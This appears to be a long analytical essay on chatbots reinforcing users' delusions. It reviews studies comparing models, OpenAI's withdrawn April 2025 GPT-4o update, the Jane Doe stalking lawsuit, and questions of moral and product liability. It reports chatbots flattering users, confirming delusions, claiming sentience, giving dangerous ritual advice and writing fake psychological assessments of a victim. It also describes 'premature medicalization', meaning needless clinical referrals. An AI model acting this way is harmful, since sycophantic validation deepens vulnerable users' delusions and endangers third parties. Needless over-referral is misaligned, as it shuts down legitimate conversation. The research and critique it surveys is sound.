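On a risk scale from 0 to 3, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 1.91, Gemini 3 Pro 1.60 and GPT-4o 1.51. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.26 and GPT-5.2 Instant 0.12. When a message described the user's reflection as a malevolent being, Grok advised driving an iron nail through the mirror while reciting Psalm 91 backwards. Grok also often added delusional material the user had not supplied.

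GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history. Claude and GPT-5.2 became safer as the history grew, and did more to question the delusion or direct Lee to help. If chatbots only mirrored their users, the models could not have responded to the same man in such different ways. Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply to each message in each condition, but the gap between the two groups of models is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

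### Where the comparisons disagree

Which chatbot looks safest depends on the test. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) sent each of eight models 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages. Another model scored the replies from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (agreeing with it or building on it). The average was 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Flash worst with 1.34, while GPT-5 scored 0.42 and GPT-4o 1.08. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never advised the user to seek help. Models did worse when the user hinted at a delusion or a dangerous plan than when he stated it outright.

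In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 user messages, one per scripted day. Four psychology students rated how far each reply treated the user as possibly ill. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the user this way from day 3, and GPT-4o only from day 22. Four models never did, including Claude Sonnet 4, the safest model in *The Psychogenic Machine*.

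The scripts probably explain this. The users in *The Psychogenic Machine* end up proposing drastic action, which is fairly easy to spot. Sterna's user is tired and lonely, and asks questions that each sound almost reasonable, such as whether his phone is listening to him or whether algorithms might be influencing his coworkers. The studies also measure different things, since a model can decline to confirm a delusion without suggesting that the user may be unwell. So neither ranking should guide anyone's choice of chatbot, but both studies found large differences in the replies to identical messages.

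There is a similar disagreement about whether GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) sent 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make, and 79 ordinary ones of similar length, to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them. With the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic statements as for ordinary ones. The ratio was 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5, but the confidence intervals (6 to 37 and 4 to 21) overlap so much that the study can't show that GPT-5 was better.

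In his psychiatry newsletter, Gratzer quotes one exchange from the study. A user said that a cosmic council had appointed him to guide humanity and asked what his priorities should be. ChatGPT called this "an incredible—and profound—calling" and gave him a list. According to The Washington Times (2026), the researchers were concerned that the free version, which poorer users rely on, was the most likely to affirm such ideas.

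This result partly supports the mirror argument. The same program answered ordinary statements well and psychotic ones badly, so what the user types clearly matters. But in a direct comparison, GPT-5 responded somewhat better than the free version to the same psychotic statements.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) did find a clear difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, starting from 14 opening messages on topics such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and homemade physics. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o produced three times as much flattery, escalation, delusional agreement and harmful advice as GPT-5, weighted by severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn. Shen's group tested single messages, so the difference between the models may appear only in longer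 conversations.

In these conversations another model, Kimi K2, played the user and reacted to each reply, so only the opening messages were identical and the test was less controlled than *DelusionEval*. But Kirgis and colleagues also compared the ChatGPT interface with the API, which programmers use to access the same models. GPT-4o behaved about twice as badly through the API, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT interface. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August 2025 and about ten times as much good as bad in October, though its name had not changed.

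A user's experience therefore depends on the model he picks, the software around it, and updates that the company may not announce. Most of the research, including the work of Nicholls and Au Yeung, uses the API, so its figures may be much too high or much too low for the products people use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented change of this kind is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew a few days later because it made the model flatter people too heavily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the problem went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

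The cause lay in the reinforcement learning stage of training, where OpenAI scores the model's replies with several "reward signals" for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

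OpenAI had tested the update before release:

- Its standard test questions gave good results, but none of the tests that decided on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.
- It gave the update to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it.
- Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI went with the users over the testers, and has since called this "the wrong call". In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". When a test measures whether people enjoy a chatbot, successful flattery improves the result.

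By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places ahead of every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Its replies became more flattering between Wednesday and Saturday because of decisions that OpenAI has described in some detail, not because the users had changed. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a chatbot's agreement comes only from the user.

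The episode shows much less about delusions. Neither account reports whether more users became deluded that weekend, and a few days is a short time to look for a change. The earlier GPT-4o that the rollback restored was also not safe. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original May 2024 release, almost a year older than the April update, and it still told Lee that "the glitches are real". They note that reports of delusions became common only about a year after that release, once updates had made the model more sycophantic, but they can't tell how much of the increase was due to press attention.

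OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat personality problems as a reason to block a release. The later scores for GPT-5.4 suggest that at least one change helped, but they don't show which.

### Memory, persona and advice to seek help

Besides reward from user ratings, another design choice that could matter is how much earlier conversation a chatbot takes into account. The original ChatGPT could work with about 3,000 words at a time, so it lost access to the earlier parts of a long conversation. Some recent models can handle hundreds of times as much, and several products also carry personal details from one chat to the next.

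A long chat history can make even a fairly safe model less safe. When Moore and colleagues placed 350 earlier messages before the test conversations, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. But a long history made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 safer in the study by Nicholls and colleagues, so length can't be harmful in itself. It seems to amplify the tendencies a model learned in training.

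Memory across separate chats is a different feature, and there is little evidence about it. OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it generally does. *DelusionEval* tested models without memory, and Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't draw on it. Many of the people in the reported cases presumably had memory switched on.

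A chatbot's persona is also partly the developer's choice. With no conversation history, GPT-4o told Nicholls's fictional user that it had no emotions or consciousness. After the full conversation, it described itself as "an emergent mind". Grok at first turned down a declaration of love, saying it had no feelings. When the researchers reworded the message to call it Anima and mention shared discoveries, it replied, "I choose you back." These shifts followed the user's lead, as the mirror argument would predict. But given the same conversations, GPT-5.4 claimed or implied sentience in 13.9% of its replies, and Grok 4.20 did so in 66.2%.

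Making chatbots colder may not fix this. Nicholls and colleagues scored warmth separately and found that it wasn't consistently associated with risk. The safer models often used their relationship with the user to help him, for instance by admitting earlier mistakes so that the change of tone wouldn't feel like a betrayal.

Models also differ in whether and when they send the user elsewhere. The two GPT-5.1 models in the study by Sterna and colleagues eventually treated the user as unwell, but in 30 days neither advised him to take a break from the chatbot, and both continued to comfort him. The three Claude 4.5 models gave that advice on 23 to 28 of the 30 days, usually with a referral to a professional. Only Claude Opus 4.5 combined it with much emotional support. In the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, GPT-4o suggested help mostly near the beginning and then less and less,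 while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on, which is surely better.

All of this help is advice given in the chatbot's replies, and none of the studies tested handing the user over to a person. In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported from the ambulance and the hospital, and ChatGPT kept chatting.

A model can recognize a user's distress and still not offer help. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created two versions of each of 30 fictional users. The two were equally distressed, but one was deluded and explained the distress as part of a spiritual mission or a bond with a living AI. When the user reached the point of self-harm or violence, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, offered help at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. Yet when the researchers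 had the models rate the user's distress before replying, the ratings were nearly the same for both versions.

The choice of model mattered more than any other factor in that study. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies to deluded users, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for the three smaller open models. With users who were distressed but not deluded, the rate was below 6% for all six models.

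### From replies to beliefs

A defender of the mirror argument can accept all of these numbers. They show that design changes a chatbot's replies, but the causal claim is about what the user comes to believe. Tests with simulated users can't settle that, because simulated users have no beliefs. Experiments on people can at least show whether a chatbot's replies change what people believe.

Several experiments suggest that flattering replies affect people's attitudes and intentions. Batista and Griffiths, whose 557 participants tried to work out a number rule, cite an earlier paper by Rathje and colleagues (2025) whose title states its finding, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, participants read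 a made-up dispute and a chatbot's reply to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. People who received the flattering replies were less inclined to make amends.

This matters for delusions because friends and relatives are the people most likely to question a strange belief. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. They compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one and, in two studies, also with one that argued back. If talking to people starts to feel like hard work, a user has another reason to stay with the chatbot, much as Dohnány and colleagues' feedback loop predicts.

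Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand instructed GPT-4 Turbo to argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory, using evidence tailored to each person's reasons for believing it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The participants were ordinary believers, not patients, though many had held their views for a long time.

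In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave sycophantic AI advice to 1,500 participants facing 30 kinds of decision. Participants who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together, even though one would expect sycophantic advice to push them further apart. This is the most awkward result for critics of sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the advice and, on average, allowed for the flattery, although a more flattering reply still had some effect on them.

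That is reassuring for everyday decisions, where even a chatbot's flattering advice contains some useful information, but less so when a man asks whether he is a prophet, because the chatbot has no independent information about that.

The experiments show that a chatbot can move people towards a false belief or away from one, and the replay studies show that developers largely determine which kind of reply a user gets. There are no experiments on people who are psychotic or becoming so. They may be harder to influence than the volunteers, or easier in the early stages, when they are still unsure. So the causal claim remains most plausible for someone whose delusion was already fixed.

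### What a safer chatbot costs

Clinicians advise against a chatbot that simply tells deluded users they are wrong. According to Aquilina and colleagues, guidance on psychosis warns against both blunt confrontation, which can make patients defensive and damage their trust, and going along with the delusion. It recommends taking the person's fear or excitement seriously without endorsing their explanation for it, and steering them towards safety and care. If a man says that his neighbours are poisoning him, one can reply that this must be frightening and ask how he is sleeping.

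A chatbot can apparently be less dismissive of a user's feelings without being more likely to confirm a delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about equally unlikely to confirm one, but GPT-5.5 was rated less dismissive, at 0.38 against 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2. The human raters often disagreed about dismissiveness, so the exact figures deserve little weight. It is unknown whether real patients would do better with either model, because every user in the study was fictional.

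A second problem is false alarms. On day 3 of Sterna's script, the user says he slept badly because he kept thinking about being watched through his devices, and asks whether companies can track people closely enough to influence their habits. Companies can do this, and many healthy people lose sleep over smaller worries. Claude Haiku 4.5 already treated this as a clinical matter and advised him to step away from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues also count this response as a failure, which they call "premature medicalization", because it ends the conversation before anyone has explained or tested anything.

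The most effective remedy that Aquilina and colleagues tried on the open models had the model first assess whether the user was deluded, then draft guidance for its reply. This made the models confirm delusions less often, but their assessments could be badly wrong. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were distressed but not deluded, and OLMo missed 80% of messages that contained delusions. The method also requires extra runs of the model for every reply, which costs money. A fixed safety instruction needs no extra runs and led to more offers of help, but any effect on how often the models confirmed delusions was too small for the study to establish.

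Fiction and religion are harder still. Nicholls and colleagues think Grok did so badly partly because it treated ambiguous messages as invitations to write a story together. Sometimes they are. A novelist and a man with a delusion could open a conversation with the same sentence, and a chatbot that always assumes illness will be useless to the novelist. *DelusionEval* counts metaphysical talk among its delusion-linked behaviours, and GPT-5.4, which endorsed almost no delusions, still scored 41.1% on it. Training a model to lower that score might also make it refuse to discuss the soul.

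A chatbot that isn't sure whether it is helping with a novel can ask, and can ask again when the user starts talking about quitting his job. This would occasionally interrupt a novelist, which seems tolerable, but it wouldn't always work, because a user who wants to keep a delusion going can answer that it is only a story.

Despite these drawbacks, companies have sold safer models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Nicholls and colleagues argue that other developers should now have to match them. These models are relevant to what lawyers call a reasonable alternative design, but the benchmarks provide only half of that comparison. They measure how chatbots treat people in trouble, and hardly measure how much less useful or pleasant a safer chatbot is for everyone else.

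The remaining cost falls on the company, which may lose customers to competitors if its chatbot agrees less than theirs. People like agreement, as OpenAI found when its test users approved of the April update. OpenAI is well placed to know how large that loss is, but it gives no figure in either of its accounts of the episode.

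## When a contribution to harm becomes responsibility for it

The company that makes a chatbot partly determines what it tells users, so the company can contribute to a user's harm. But contributing to a harm doesn't always make someone responsible for it. A driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has contributed to the child's injury, but we don't blame him if he was driving slowly, couldn't see the child and had no time to brake.

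People usually hold someone morally responsible for a harm when four conditions are met:

- **Contribution:** what they did made the harm happen, or made it worse.
- **Knowledge:** they knew that such a harm could follow, or would have known if they had taken reasonable care.
- **Control:** they could have acted differently.
- **Acceptable alternative:** acting differently would not have cost too much.

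Each condition is a matter of degree, so responsibility is too. If a maker clearly meets all four, it is hard to defend the duty premise, that a maker has no duty to prevent its chatbot from reinforcing users' delusions.

Makers' control over what a chatbot says is the easiest condition to establish, since different models give very different replies to the same messages. Contribution is harder to establish, because no one has proved in any reported case that the user would have stayed well without the chatbot. Whether makers knew of the risk depends on when the conversations took place.

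### What the makers knew, and when

Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Their account and other public documents give this sequence:

- **2020:** OpenAI staff looked into Replika, whose companion chatbots ran on an OpenAI model. Some users said they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, asked the model about eating disorders and suicide, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance.
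- **2021–2022:** A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models", and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy.
- **August 2023:** Østergaard published his warning about people prone to delusions.
- **Autumn 2024:** OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes.
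- **March 2025:** Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update over the doubts of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then withdrew it.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and released GPT-5, which was less validating.
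- **October 2025:** OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- **December 2025:** Forty-two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and twelve other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". That is true of emotional dependence, eating disorders and suicide, which she was worried about in 2020, but delusion is a different harm. Østergaard predicted it, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that anyone at OpenAI had read his editorial. The evidence that OpenAI knew something was wrong therefore begins with the emails of March 2025, though the users who sent them were delighted.

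A company can also be at fault for not looking for harm. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress. After the Replika episode, OpenAI had some reason to look for distress too, though how much is debatable, since most people were using ChatGPT as a better search engine.

OpenAI's worst-looking decision came after the April update, when it went back to the version it had released in late March, although Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. So OpenAI chose to keep a version it knew flattered people, but it's less clear that it understood by then that flattery could reinforce delusions,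 rather than just annoy people.

OpenAI had much less excuse by October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* described new tests of how its models respond to users who may have delusions, psychosis or mania. The company also said that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, so a safer design was plainly possible. That same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

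Altman described the people at risk as "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the problem, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Even the low end of Scott Alexander's rough estimate, one user in 100,000 each year, would be 8,000 people for a chatbot with 800 million users. The maker can know that some users will be affected without knowing which ones.

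The December letter matters more for other companies, because there is less evidence of what they knew before it. In the letter, attorneys general from 38 states, three territories and the District of Columbia wrote that chatbots had harmed both vulnerable people and "people without prior vulnerabilities". They told the companies to keep monitoring their products after release and asked for 16 safeguards, including permanent on-screen warnings, independent audits and the separation of revenue and safety decisions.

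The letter is weak evidence about what causes delusions because it relies heavily on press reports and defines "delusional output" as anything false or likely to mislead the user, which has little to do with the psychiatric term. But it did put its recipients on notice, so none of them can plausibly claim to have been unaware of the risk in 2026.

### A warning about one user

Knowing that some users will come to harm is different from knowing that a particular man is dangerous. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco in April, alleges that OpenAI had several warnings about Doe's ex-boyfriend. Doe did not have direct access to his chat logs and relied on emails and documents he had sent her.

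He was a 53-year-old entrepreneur. After months of heavy GPT-4o use, he believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. Doe alleges that GPT-4o encouraged both beliefs. It also wrote dozens of reports about her styled as psychological assessments, one of which scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

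According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account on 28 August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and the company closed it. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld its decision the same day. The next day it restored the account and apologised. He then emailed the safety team a link to a report that named Doe, and the team answered with advice about logging in. He replied, begging them to call him about "a matter of life or death" and saying he was writing 215 scientific papers "so fast I don't even have time to read".

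On 13 November Doe herself wrote to OpenAI. She named him as her stalker and said that ChatGPT's authoritative-sounding documents were validating his "severe, reality-distorting beliefs". OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

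OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was, in Bloomberg Law's words, "first informed of the situation". That is hard to reconcile with what Doe says happened in November, unless "the situation" means his imminent release from custody. A spokesperson said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) that the company was reviewing the complaint and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

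The weapons flag is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it wasn't a flag for delusion and may have been a false alarm. Doe alleges that the employee who restored the account in August could see a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But her evidence for that title is a screenshot the user sent her in late September, about four weeks after the account was restored, so the conversation may not have existed when the employee looked.

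Her own letter is much stronger. If OpenAI received it as she says, it knew about this user and this victim from 13 November. It also had control, since it had already closed his account once, and reading the account again would have taken very little effort. Contribution is the least certain of the four. He might have become deluded and stalked her without ChatGPT, though he would have struggled to write so many official-looking reports alone. Doe's lawyers write that GPT-4o "did not merely echo the user's accusations" because it made them look scientific. That contributed to what happened to her, even if it added nothing to his delusion.

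In another case, a woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company can't easily argue this if a victim has already warned it about the user.

### What a deluded user is responsible for

Users can also meet the four conditions, but for them a great deal depends on when they acted.

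Shah and Morrin's patient made some choices before he became ill, including taking magic mushrooms and other drugs. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, on the grounds that the offender could have stayed sober. By the same reasoning, the patient bears some responsibility for becoming manic, at least if he knew that the drugs could do that. It's harder to hold him responsible for believing a chatbot that told him he was enlightened, because he had little reason to expect that when he took the mushrooms.

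Giving a chatbot a persona is usually even more innocent. The man in the chat logs who asked for a prophet was writing stories about cosmology, and few people would expect to end up believing in their own character. Evading safeguards looks worse, because the user knows the company is trying to prevent something. But an act that would be reckless in the first week of a conversation can be a symptom of delusion by the sixth. The user who kept pasting in a message to preserve a chatbot's personality may already have believed that it was alive and that he was saving it.

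A deluded person's ability to judge evidence is impaired. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) considers when someone might not be to blame for believing that a chatbot is conscious. A newcomer who knows little about AI may reasonably infer consciousness from humanlike conversation, and is not at fault if he would change his mind when shown evidence. Someone who keeps the belief because it is comforting, and explains the evidence away, is reasoning badly. Peters argues that many people who hold the belief irrationally are "epistemically blameworthy", meaning at fault for how they handle evidence.

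Peters recommends referring users with delusions to mental health experts. To decide whether an irrational belief is excusable, he borrows the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of "epistemic innocence". Roughly, an irrational belief is innocent if it significantly helps the person gain knowledge or understanding, and a less irrational belief could not have done the same.

This test seems wrong for a psychotic user. A man who thinks the FBI is after him may get no such benefit from his delusion, but we still don't blame him for it, because he can't weigh the evidence against it normally. Blame for a belief is also different from blame for a harm, since a man can be careless about what he believes and never hurt anyone.

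Chatbot makers can hinder users' judgment. Peters points out that Replika's owners advertise an "empathetic friend" that "cares", but state on a separate page of their site that "Replika is not a sentient being". He calls this "strategic pretence" and thinks those who do it are blameworthy for misleading people. If a lonely user believes the advertisement, he makes a mistake that the company encouraged.

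The case of Doe's ex-boyfriend shows how hard it can be to separate choice from illness. In an email quoted in the complaint, he wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken" but, after "thousands of hours" of input, now scored him as "a level 10 in sanity". A defender of the mirror argument can say that he kept pushing until the chatbot agreed with him. But if he was already deluded, that persistence was probably part of the illness. By his own account, the chatbot also started with a better answer and later changed it.

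Whether a deluded person is responsible for acting on his belief is a further question. English judges addressed it in 1843, after Daniel M'Naghten, who had delusions of persecution, killed the prime minister's secretary. They said that someone who is deluded but otherwise sane should be judged as if the facts were as he imagined them. Under that rule, a man who kills because he wrongly thinks someone is about to kill him has an excuse, but a man who kills to avenge an imaginary insult does not. Doe's ex-boyfriend would have no excuse for threatening her, because threats would have been wrong even if she had mistreated him as he believed. But the rule assumes that a delusion leaves the rest of a person's judgement intact. That is doubtful for someone in a manic episode, and a court found the ex-boyfriend unfit to stand trial.

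### Relatives, doctors and distributors

Relatives are often the first to know but have little control. Doe alleges that in July 2025 she urged her ex-boyfriend to see a mental health professional, and that he consulted ChatGPT before replying that he had never met anyone qualified to judge his work. Clinicians can do more once a patient reaches them, as the doctors of the 19-year-old who talked to "Noah" did. The Danish patient's doctors did less about ChatGPT, but few doctors at the time would have known to ask about it.

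Companies other than the maker may also have some control. In *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday says that "producers, promoters, and distributors" must all make sure chatbots are safe before they go on sale. In 2020, OpenAI was only a supplier to Replika. The two companies parted ways after OpenAI's staff raised concerns, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. The case against investors is weaker. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the pressure on OpenAI to justify its valuation, but don't report that any investor knew about deluded users.

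### Four cases

Two imaginary users help show where the positions differ. Ruth has told a chatbot that she was in hospital with psychosis last year and has stopped taking her medication. Tom has told it nothing that suggests illness. Both develop a fixed, false belief that their neighbours are filming them.

In one version, the user says the neighbours have a hidden camera, and the chatbot agrees (it echoes). In the other, the user only asks why the light next door is on at 3 a.m., and the chatbot suggests a hidden camera (it initiates).

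| Case | Mirror argument | Shared-delusion view | The four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, chatbot echoes | Her illness is to blame | User and chatbot built the belief together, so the maker shares responsibility | Maker responsible if the agreement made her worse, since she had disclosed her illness |
| Ruth, chatbot initiates | Her illness, but only if she would have relapsed anyway | Maker has a larger share | Strongest case against the maker |
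| Tom, chatbot echoes | Tom, or an illness nobody had noticed | Maker shares responsibility | Weakest case against the maker |
| Tom, chatbot initiates | No good answer without a hidden illness | Maker has a larger share | Maker responsible, because the suggestion was careless whoever was asking |

The mirror argument is weak whenever the chatbot introduces the delusional belief, because the user had no such belief for it to reflect. A defender can reply that Tom must have been vulnerable all along, but that reply would excuse every chatbot maker in every case if the only evidence for his vulnerability is that he became deluded.

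Ruth's history makes it more likely that she would have relapsed without the chatbot, which weakens the claim that its maker contributed to the harm. But it also makes the harm much easier to foresee. So someone defending the maker by stressing how ill a user was may be strengthening the case that the maker should have been careful with that user, at least if the illness was visible in the conversation.

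Nobody at the company knew about Ruth's illness, because she told a chatbot and not an employee. But the company can design the chatbot to respond to such information without any employee reading it.

The views disagree mainly about the case where the chatbot echoes Tom's remark about the camera, which might be true but which the chatbot can't check. The mirror argument leaves responsibility with Tom. On the shared-delusion view, the chatbot's agreement helped shape what the belief became, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. Under the four conditions, the answer depends on the date. In 2023, a maker could reasonably say that it didn't expect a few agreeable replies to have this effect on anyone. By 2026 it knows that they might, so it needs a good reason for making a chatbot that agrees when it can't tell whether the user is right.

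### The objection from agency

Blaming makers can seem to treat users as unable to think for themselves. Some OpenAI employees took this view of Replika in 2020, arguing that adults should be allowed to do what they want. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, published a sceptical analysis of Doe's case titled *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*. The analysis bases the argument for giving AI output free speech protection chiefly on users' interest in having products without undue legal restraints.

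Blaming the maker doesn't generally make the user less responsible. The objection assumes that it does, because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided between them. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, each is as much to blame as if he had been alone on duty. Blame has no fixed total, even though courts have to divide damages into shares that add up to 100%. A man who took dangerous drugs was no less reckless because a chatbot later praised his "billion-pound brain", and his recklessness doesn't reduce any blame the maker bears for that praise.

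One party's conduct can still reduce the other's responsibility by changing what the other knew or could do. A user who disguises a plan as fiction makes the danger harder for the maker to recognise. Likewise, a maker that presents a flattering chatbot as impartial gives the user less reason to doubt it.

The appeal to agency is also hard to reconcile with the mirror argument. David Sacks blamed "pre-existing problems", and someone whose illness produced his delusion didn't choose it. A defender can't say that the user made a decision freely and also that his illness left him no choice about it.

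Agency matters more when a court or company decides what to do about a user. For example, a court ordered that the account of Doe's ex-boyfriend stay locked, although he was not a party to the case and so could not assert his own free speech rights. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) raises this problem. One can hold OpenAI responsible for what its chatbot told him and still think he should have had a hearing.

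## Whether a chatbot is a product and when its design is defective

A company that is morally responsible for someone's delusion doesn't have to pay for the harm unless the user or his family has a legal claim. Many of the people suing OpenAI rely on product liability, the branch of law that deals with injuries from faulty goods. They have to show that the chatbot is a product and that it was defective, and OpenAI disputes both.

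### Strict liability, negligence and kinds of defect

In negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and somebody was hurt as a result. In strict liability, it pays if a defect in its product hurt somebody, however careful the company was. California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability in 1963, in a case about a man who was hit in the head by a piece of wood that flew out of his power tool. Judges who favour strict liability often argue that a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers, while the injured person would bear it alone.

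American courts recognise three kinds of defect:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a flaw in one unit, such as a hairline crack that makes a soda bottle explode.
- A **design defect** affects every unit, because the maker planned the product badly.
- A **warning defect** is a failure to tell people about a risk that isn't obvious.

Manufacturing defects have little to do with chatbots, since everyone who uses a given version gets the same model. Even a reply OpenAI never intended, such as one urging a manic man to refuse olanzapine, comes from the model it decided to release, which weakens the argument that the reply is a faulty unit. The lawsuits therefore concentrate on design and warnings. The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* pleads both under strict liability and again under negligence, so the family still has a case if a judge decides that ChatGPT isn't a product.

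### Three tests for a defective design

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), which concerned a man injured while operating a high-lift loader, California's Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect:

- **Consumer expectations:** the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- **Risk-benefit:** the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the maker then fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users.

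The court restricted the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). A driver's ankles were badly injured when a wheel of her Camaro broke loose in a collision and crushed the floor under her feet. Ordinary people know that a car shouldn't explode at a traffic light, but they don't know how a wheel bracket should behave in a crash at a particular angle. The court held that jurors may rely on consumer expectations only where everyday experience tells them how safe the product should be. For technical questions, they have to weigh the design's risks against its benefits.

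Many other states use a test close to the one in the *Third Restatement of Torts*, a 1998 summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. That test requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design. Courts weigh risks and benefits much as they do under California's risk-benefit test, but the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

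### The tests applied to an agreeable chatbot

Suppose Tom, the imaginary user who told a chatbot that his neighbours had a hidden camera, sues the chatbot's maker. The chatbot agreed with him for six weeks, and he ended up in hospital.

Under the consumer expectations test, Tom's lawyer would argue that nobody expects a helpful assistant to spend six weeks confirming a user's belief that his neighbours are filming him. The maker would cite *Soule* and reply that chatbots are new, that people have no settled idea of how often one should disagree, and that only an expert can explain the effects of training a model to agree less. Both have a point, depending on what the chatbot said. Jurors can use ordinary experience to judge a chatbot that tells a patient to stop taking his antipsychotic, just as they can with a car that explodes at a traffic light. A chatbot that calls Tom's suspicion "understandable"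 is closer to the wheel bracket in *Soule*, which jurors needed expert evidence to judge.

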